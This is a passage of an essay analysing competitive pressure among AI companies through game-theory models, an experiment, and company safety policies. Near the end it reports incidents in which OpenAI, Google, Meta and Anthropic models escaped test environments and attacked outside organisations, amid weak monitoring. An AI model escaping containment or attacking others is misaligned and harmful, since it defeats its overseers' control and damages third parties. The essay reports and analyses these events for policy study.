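Lack of trust does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each company thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to keep racing, which limits how often two rational companies can fail to stop. If each company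 thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is low. It makes stopping first safer, but it also reduces the downside of racing until the rival has demonstrably stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, cutting the average delay below about 28 months eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

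All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a variant in which the risk from existing technology persists. A company's choice then depends on how much further development adds to the risk, relative to the sum of the existing risk and the company's discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and a step adds two percentage points to the yearly risk. If the existing risk is 10% a year, the step reduces the company's future value by about a tenth. If the existing risk is 30%, it reduces that value by about a twentieth. A company that expected the step to raise its profits by 8% would therefore refuse it when the existing risk is 10% but take it when the risk is 30%. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

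### Adjustable speed and a moving safety threshold

Pacing is better described as adjusting speed than as stopping for good. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), each company can choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed below the companies' maximum. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk continues, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

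In this model, pacing means that two equally advanced companies move forward together along the threshold. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before waiting. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own development raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers them.

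| Hazard from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at every stage |

At the lower cutoff, two companies do equally well by pacing together or racing together. Above the higher one, a company gains by slowing down even if its rival always races. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard of 0.9, between the two, to calculate what happens when a company with a slight lead slows down against a rival determined to race. The company gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start, so racing is the rational reply.

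These regions resemble those of the worked game, except when risk is low. In the worked game's low-risk region, the companies race even though both would prefer that both pace. Below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, the companies earn more when both race than when both pace, so an agreement to pace would appeal only to people outside the companies who bear the risk. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about those people's losses.

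Faster safety progress helps pacing, mainly because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety moves at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is very close to full speed. If capability is already far enough above the threshold, level companies race even when they are following the pacing strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up and they would be exposed to risk while they waited. Restraint is therefore easier to establish before capability gets far above the threshold.

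Because a paused company can restart in this model, each company can also threaten to race permanently if the other stops pacing. Below the higher cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if both companies do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together.

The threat is weaker if companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn of it only at deployment. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival can't remove. Above the higher cutoff, companies can sustain pacing with any lag, and below the lower one they can't sustain it even with a short lag. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum lag is about 0.6 units of time, a little over half the average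 time to disaster once a company is racing above the threshold. This is a reason to let outsiders see models that companies use only internally, and Fudenberg and Koh give embedded evaluators as an example.

### Why information raises risk in one model and lowers it in others

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies restrain themselves more easily when they can see a rival stop or watch its capabilities. The results are compatible because companies use the information differently in the two cases.

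In the 2016 model, a team learns how close its rival is and then decides once how much safety to give up in order to win. It can't offer to slow down if its rival does the same, and the rival couldn't react to such an offer. In the 2026 models, companies make repeated decisions, so each can match a rival's restraint or punish a rival that shows none. Seeing a company stop encourages its rivals to stop too, and seeing it speed up lets them respond before its lead grows.

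In a real race, information about a competitor can push a company to go faster or reassure it. A report that a competitor is six weeks behind might lead a company to skip a month of testing if it has no way to respond except by going faster. The same report could reassure a company that has an agreement with that competitor, because it shows that the competitor hasn't sped up. Disclosure is therefore most useful alongside an arrangement that sets out what companies may do in response.

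### How large could the effect of competition be?

The models so far show which outcomes are possible, but not when they would happen. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November paper, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models a race among three laboratories and estimates its timing in months and the probabilities of its outcomes. The model covers the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capabilities research, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

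In the model, racing laboratories use 50% of their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Progress continues at such a low share because total compute is assumed to double every six months.

The figures for racing are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which reached them by judgement. Gan also adjusts the strength of competition until racing laboratories choose the 50% share that the model starts from. The model adds the comparison with a common rule, which depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan sets this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure from the scenario. If safety knowledge didn't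 accumulate at all, neither racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow down.

The common rule is also much stricter than most proposals for pacing. It would nearly end deliberate capability research for several years, and the calculation leaves out what customers and the public would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

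Gan distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories go faster. One is the contest for commercial leadership, which a laboratory is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is the hazard externality: a laboratory's speed adds to the risk of catastrophe, but the laboratory ignores the part of that risk that falls on others. With three equal laboratories, each counts only a third of the risk it adds.

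Under the common rule, a laboratory accepts an extra month of delay only if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, to make up for receiving the payoff later. A racing laboratory requires about 8.3 points, of which the contest contributes 7.5 and the hazard externality 0.5.

The split between the contest and the hazard externality looks less one-sided when Gan measures it by the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first lowers that chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap to the contest. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other, since a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger has less reason to hold back from pursuing the prize.

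| Assumed chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average. Below a risk of about 12%, Gan's method no longer works, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories past the 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed. The claim that the commercial prize drives the race therefore holds best for people who think the danger is very high.

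The risk also rises with the number of competitors. With two laboratories instead of three, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, the period lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81%.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

In Gan's three-laboratory model, if one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals also cut back, from 50% of compute to 35%, rather than taking over the missing work. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction is substantial, though only 27% of what a rule binding all three laboratories would achieve.

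Most of this benefit comes from an assumption, though. Gan attributes a third of the total danger to each laboratory's own system, so removing one laboratory's contribution would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points. If the danger depended solely on the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the restrained laboratory would help only by making its rivals slow down, and they might not. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize for leadership is large compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is small. Gan's chosen numbers lie exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

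Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still chooses how much to spend on capability research and gains as much as before from going faster. This result follows almost directly from how the model works, and we can't infer much from it about how good the audits will be. Better safety work could still reduce the risk. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories respond by raising their research share to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

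According to Gan, laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each one's research would affect the danger from all of them. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also covers only danger from AI that escapes its developers' control, so it omits the danger of people misusing what the laboratories shared.

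### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026, first released in December 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse does nothing to deter companies or countries from racing.

Two players compete to deploy AGI first. With probability π the system is safe and the first player wins its value, V. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deployment costs the first player I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

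- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The term for catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Racing is better than waiting whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, its value is 10 and deployment costs 1. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, the player that deploys expects −6 and the player that waits expects −10. If the loss is 200, the expected payoffs become −96 and −100. The advantage of going first is 4 in both cases. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy even though they expect a loss, and this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

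The algebra is right, but Tan's comparison assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Both players would prefer that neither deploys, an outcome worth 0 to each, but the model doesn't compare deploying with that outcome. The survival chance also cancels out in the worked game when the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk, although mutual pacing is still stable whenever p is above 1/4.

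Tan acknowledges the difference. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, safe development can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race, when both players can still choose to cooperate, and that once a race is under way, each player takes the other's acceleration as given. That may be true of some rivals at some times, but Tan's model assumes it and so can't be evidence for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies already in a race stop because they expect their rivals to respond.

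The same assumption explains Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. If a rival will deploy in any case, a player has no reason to hold back after learning that AI is more dangerous. But in the worked game, a disaster that raised both companies' estimate of p from 10% to 40% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At 60%, pacing would be the better choice even against a rival that races.

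Tan's model is more persuasive about companies that consider themselves more careful than their rivals. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the term for catastrophe no longer cancels and becomes another reason to deploy first. In the example above, suppose the rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe. The advantage of going first then rises from 4 to 6 if a catastrophe means a loss of 20, and to 24 if it means a loss of 200. The players most afraid of AI therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two players can each believe their own system is the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier.

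Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty on only the deploying player, such as a deposit forfeited for deploying without a safety certificate, which would break the symmetry. The second is to guarantee the loser part of the prize, which would reduce the fear of coming second. With the numbers above and a loss of 20 from catastrophe, the loser would need about 48% of the prize for deployment to match the players' joint interest. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

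### What the companies' leaders say they would do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too and that it would be better for the world, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* interpreted their answers as describing a prisoner's dilemma.

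Their remarks fit an assurance game at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. Players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so a company that says a joint slowdown would be better could be in either. If it were sure that its rivals were holding back, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would hold back in an assurance game. Hassabis's answer, taken at face value, suggests an assurance game, as does Anthropic's later statement that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading laboratories did so in a way it could verify.

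This is weak evidence, because the answers didn't commit either man's company to anything. Even a company that intended to cheat would want its rivals, regulators and staff to believe that it would cooperate. A chief executive who wants to slow down may also have investors who don't. Experiments offer a different kind of evidence, because players have to make actual choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play a game in which unsafe development earns more in every round but has a downside that comes later.

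Amodei's word "enforceable" is consistent with either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, companies mainly need good reason to believe that their rivals have slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties large enough to remove the gain from cheating. Amodei may doubt that companies could see what their rivals were doing, or he may expect some to cheat even if they knew that everyone else was complying.

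## What do people and companies do under competitive pressure?

Formal models show what competitors would do if they calculated correctly. Real people may be more trusting or more reckless. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, put them in pairs and had each one run an imaginary company in a technology race.

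### Volunteers in a simulated race

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more units of the experiment's currency per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two companies split if they tied.

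Unsafe development also created a risk of a setback that wiped out everything the company had earned. This risk equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. A player with a 60% maximum who chose unsafe development in half the rounds therefore ran a 30% risk. Only companies that won or tied faced this risk, and losers kept their small earnings from each round.

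Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. Players with a maximum risk of 90% would choose safe development more often than players with 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members did choose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the signs of the test statistics and regression coefficients fit this reading.)

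The rules may explain why the increase from 60% to 90% made so little difference. The table shows what a company could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, rival always safe | Unsafe once, rival always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
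| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player facing a safe rival does very badly by always playing unsafe, but very well by playing unsafe for a single round, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback. Players who wanted only to edge ahead therefore had nearly as much reason to do so at 90% as at 60%. When the maximum is 10%, two players who are always unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always safe, so unsafe play in that group wasn't necessarily a failure to cooperate.

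After their planned tests showed nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In a model that included both players' last moves and the gap between the players, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a player's chance of choosing unsafe development from 50% to about 70%. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

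The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two full models, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of unsafe play by about a quarter. The other full model, which leaves out a player's opening move, gives a similar estimate that isn't statistically significant. But among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again in both models. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to be unsafe later, though this effect is only marginally significant in the full model that includes the opening move.

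Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population in which successful strategies spread. Constant unsafe play does best when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to start with unsafe play and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with safe play and then copy. The simulation matches the volunteers' behavior best when success has almost no influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that much of their behavior was noise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, has funded Han's research on this subject. The failed predictions are some evidence that the researchers did not simply report what a funder might have liked.

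### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote *Humans Are More Diverse*, which tested seven language models in the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, and 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

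Players with similar averages can behave very differently. The researchers grouped games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk.

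It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in depth on one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the rules, even when the payoffs were the same, from never choosing unsafe development in some stories to choosing it in about a third of rounds in others.

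GPT-5-nano was just as easy to steer in races with three to five companies. The leading company was unsafe 6% of the time when the model's instructions described a cautious executive, and 63% of the time when they described a risk-seeking one. Because these figures come from particular models under particular instructions, they would be a poor basis for predicting what a company would do, or even what the same models would do if a company asked them to plan a release.

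### From players to firms

Every volunteer in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival. With no comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have played unsafely for the extra 1.4 units per round even without a rival.

The danger also fell only on the winner. A real AI accident could harm people who have no stake in the company, which gives a developer less reason to be careful than a volunteer had. On the other hand, companies have regulators, customers, lawyers and staff who may object, unlike the volunteers. The volunteers also couldn't talk to each other, make an agreement or stop the race. Nearly half of them lived in or came from South Africa, and they didn't need experience running an AI company to take part.

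Copying is the finding most likely to carry over, because people also copy each other in many other repeated games. Players copy safe choices as well as risky ones, so a player whose rival has just been safe is more likely to be safe too. If companies do the same, seeing what rivals are doing would be valuable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

With real companies, it is also hard to tell whether competition caused a decision or merely excused it. A company that blames its rivals might have made the same decision without them, perhaps to earn revenue sooner, since even a monopolist has launch dates and investors. The most useful evidence is therefore what a company did before it began citing competition, and what it does when its rivals give it no excuse.

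### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

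Anthropic revised the policy several times before it dropped that promise. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes these changes to immature testing methods, the burden of frequent evaluations and a revised view of the threats. It doesn't mention rivals, so either competition played little part in those decisions or Anthropic left it out.

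Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gives competition as the main reason for removing the unilateral promise. Anthropic says the old policy bound it whatever other developers did, although the danger to society depends on all of them. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but no one can bring it about alone.

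Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected to have to choose between pausing and staying at the frontier, but it concedes in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Competition could plausibly have caused that expectation. By February 2026 Anthropic had rivals close behind it, and no US law would have made them stop if it did. But the same reasoning could have led to a narrower change, in which Anthropic kept the promise and added an exception for when a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without safeguards. Instead, Anthropic chose to continue by default and hold back only in exceptional cases. Competition explains why a company would want a way out of its promise much better than it explains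 why the way out had to be so broad.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and with reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also says it will keep its current protections against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do.

An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay development. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay only while it kept a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for its own safety. It would then delay until Anthropic's safeguards were at least as good. Anthropic's working definition of "highly capable" is a model that could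 compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If a competitor is close behind and Anthropic can't tell how careful that competitor is, neither of these conditions applies and Anthropic need not delay. This will often be the case, because companies keep much of their work secret. Anthropic admits that it will frequently not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

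Suppose "strong evidence" means being 90% sure that the rival is holding back. With the payoffs in the simple two-company game described earlier, a company should require that much certainty before slowing down only if each racing company has about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. At lower risks it should race anyway, and at higher risks it should accept less certainty. The payoffs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The more dangerous Anthropic believes racing is, the harder it is to justify waiting for strong evidence about rivals before slowing down.

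Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see the change as a broken promise, and that some now regard every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. Such frequent revisions may help the policy keep up with the technology, but they give rivals little to rely on when deciding whether to slow down.

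### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take their competitors' actions into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

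Google DeepMind is less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says they will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on "whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

| Company | What rivals' conduct can change | What happens if the company can't tell what rivals are doing |
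|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards for one kind of capability | The safeguards stay as they are |
| Google DeepMind | It may not adopt the framework's measures | The framework doesn't specify |
| Anthropic | It must delay development if rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful | It may continue |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest on paper, because the company can relax its safeguards only after showing that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic's appendix has the opposite default, though it concerns delaying a model rather than the strength of safeguards. Anthropic is free to continue until it has good evidence that its rivals are behaving well or have fallen behind.

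All three companies also judge for themselves whether they meet their own conditions. A requirement to stay "more protective" than a rival limits a race to the bottom only if an outsider can compare the two companies' safeguards. Otherwise each company can honestly believe its own safeguards are better, as the companies in Tan's model do, and both can relax them.

### Shortened tests and overridden warnings

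In May 2024, OpenAI finished safety tests on GPT-4o, then its newest model, in one week. The company had already invited staff to a launch party, and three people told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One of them said that "we basically failed at the process".

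The Sun Journal reported that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Jan Leike, an executive who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another former employee, William Saunders, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

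The preparedness team's defence is partly right, because a test that needs five days doesn't improve if it takes longer. But testers also need time to investigate surprising results, and managers need to be able to delay a launch because of them. A company makes a delay harder if it plans the launch party before the tests begin.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had again shortened its safety testing, this time from months to days. Automation can make some tests faster, so the change doesn't by itself show that the testing got worse, but outsiders could no longer assume that anyone had studied a new model for long.

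A more serious case came to light in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

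The Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than the memories of former staff, but it doesn't show that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the incident. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had also found ways to read OpenAI's internal communications and its users' chat logs, and that the company at first disregarded their reports.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw. This contradicts the researchers' account. Pusateri also accepted that the company needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

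It is unclear whether competition caused this conduct. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with a rival in mind. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems. However, the executives' reported answer to their employees was about the release schedule and did not mention a competitor. A company might keep to a schedule because of rivals, customers, investors or pride.

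Google, Meta and Anthropic face much the same competition, and all three have disclosed that their own systems escaped tests and attacked outside computers. Competition could explain this, but so could the difficulty of controlling the systems. According to 杨, OpenAI had the most incidents that it classed internally as worrying. Shared competition can't explain a difference between competitors, so some of the difference must come from OpenAI's own management, unless it ran more tests or recorded incidents more thoroughly.

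Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, takes a similar view. He told the Times that poor security and careless training were partly OpenAI's own problem, but that other AI companies were not much better. On this evidence, competition probably pushed OpenAI to launch sooner, but it did not require executives to dismiss a warning about monitoring. They could have added monitoring before other companies did, though this would have caused some delay.

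### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI's conduct after the incident counts against the idea that no company can ever slow down alone. In August 2026 it announced a pause on some of its work while its main competitors carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing the release of some models or giving selected partners access first, but that neither was stopping. By late September OpenAI had suspended the release of GPT-6.1, according to 杨.

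Anthropic didn't match the pause. It told Axios that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That's a reasonable answer if it's true, since a company shouldn't have to stop over a problem that only its rival has. But Anthropic had also reported an escape. If each company sees a rival's pause as a sign of that rival's failings, pausing won't spread between them as safe play did among the volunteers.

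The pause also came only after public harm and during intense scrutiny, when carrying on as before would itself have been damaging. It is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to an incident than of whether they would slow down to prevent one. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

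### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes others to adopt it. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use safety techniques that the company publishes. Talented people prefer to work at such a company, so other employers have to match its practices. Published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the whole industry.

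Amodei's main evidence is about hiring. Many recruits told him they had joined his company because of some responsible practice, and he asked each of them to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible because researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei doesn't identify the practices or the companies, so nobody else can check how often this happened or how much the rivals changed. He also leads the company whose strategy the story supports.

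Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order is consistent with Anthropic having set an example. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that one company led the others to adopt theirs, because all three faced similar regulatory pressure. Governments were pressing companies for such policies around the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

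Anthropic's influence on the law may matter more than its influence on rivals. GovAI considers frameworks of this kind a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A legislature can more easily require something that several companies already do, because those companies can hardly argue that it's impossible. Once the practice is required by law, a rival can't gain an advantage by dropping it. In this version of the race to the top, a voluntary practice matters mainly because it can become a legal requirement. The White House Accord may be another case, since it supports something close to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised.

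Reporting duties and published frameworks spread, but legislators did not adopt the most demanding practice, Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic itself gave up that promise. The practices that spread most easily seem to be those that put a company at little disadvantage when its rivals ignore them.

There is better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep some of its limits. It refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Dubach, the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in the company's favour. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission, and its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations is consistent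 with this. These cases show that competition doesn't force a company to accept every profitable use of its models. They would count as a race to the top only if they also changed what other companies do.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy: a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for customers and contracts. He suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between companies. On the evidence up to May 2026, he thinks capabilities were spreading faster. He doesn't measure either rate, and the two would be hard to measure on the same scale, but this is the right kind of evidence to look for. If safety practices always arrive later than the capabilities they are meant to control, the risk can grow even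 while every company's practices improve.

The strongest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the removal of the promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

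The number of signatures measures distrust but doesn't settle whether the charge is right. People may also have signed for opposite reasons. Those who want faster progress may think Anthropic's warnings are insincere, while those who want a pause may believe the warnings and think the company ignores them. The statement does have a good factual case, because Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, Claude writes most of the company's code, and the company withdrew its promise before any rival had tested it.

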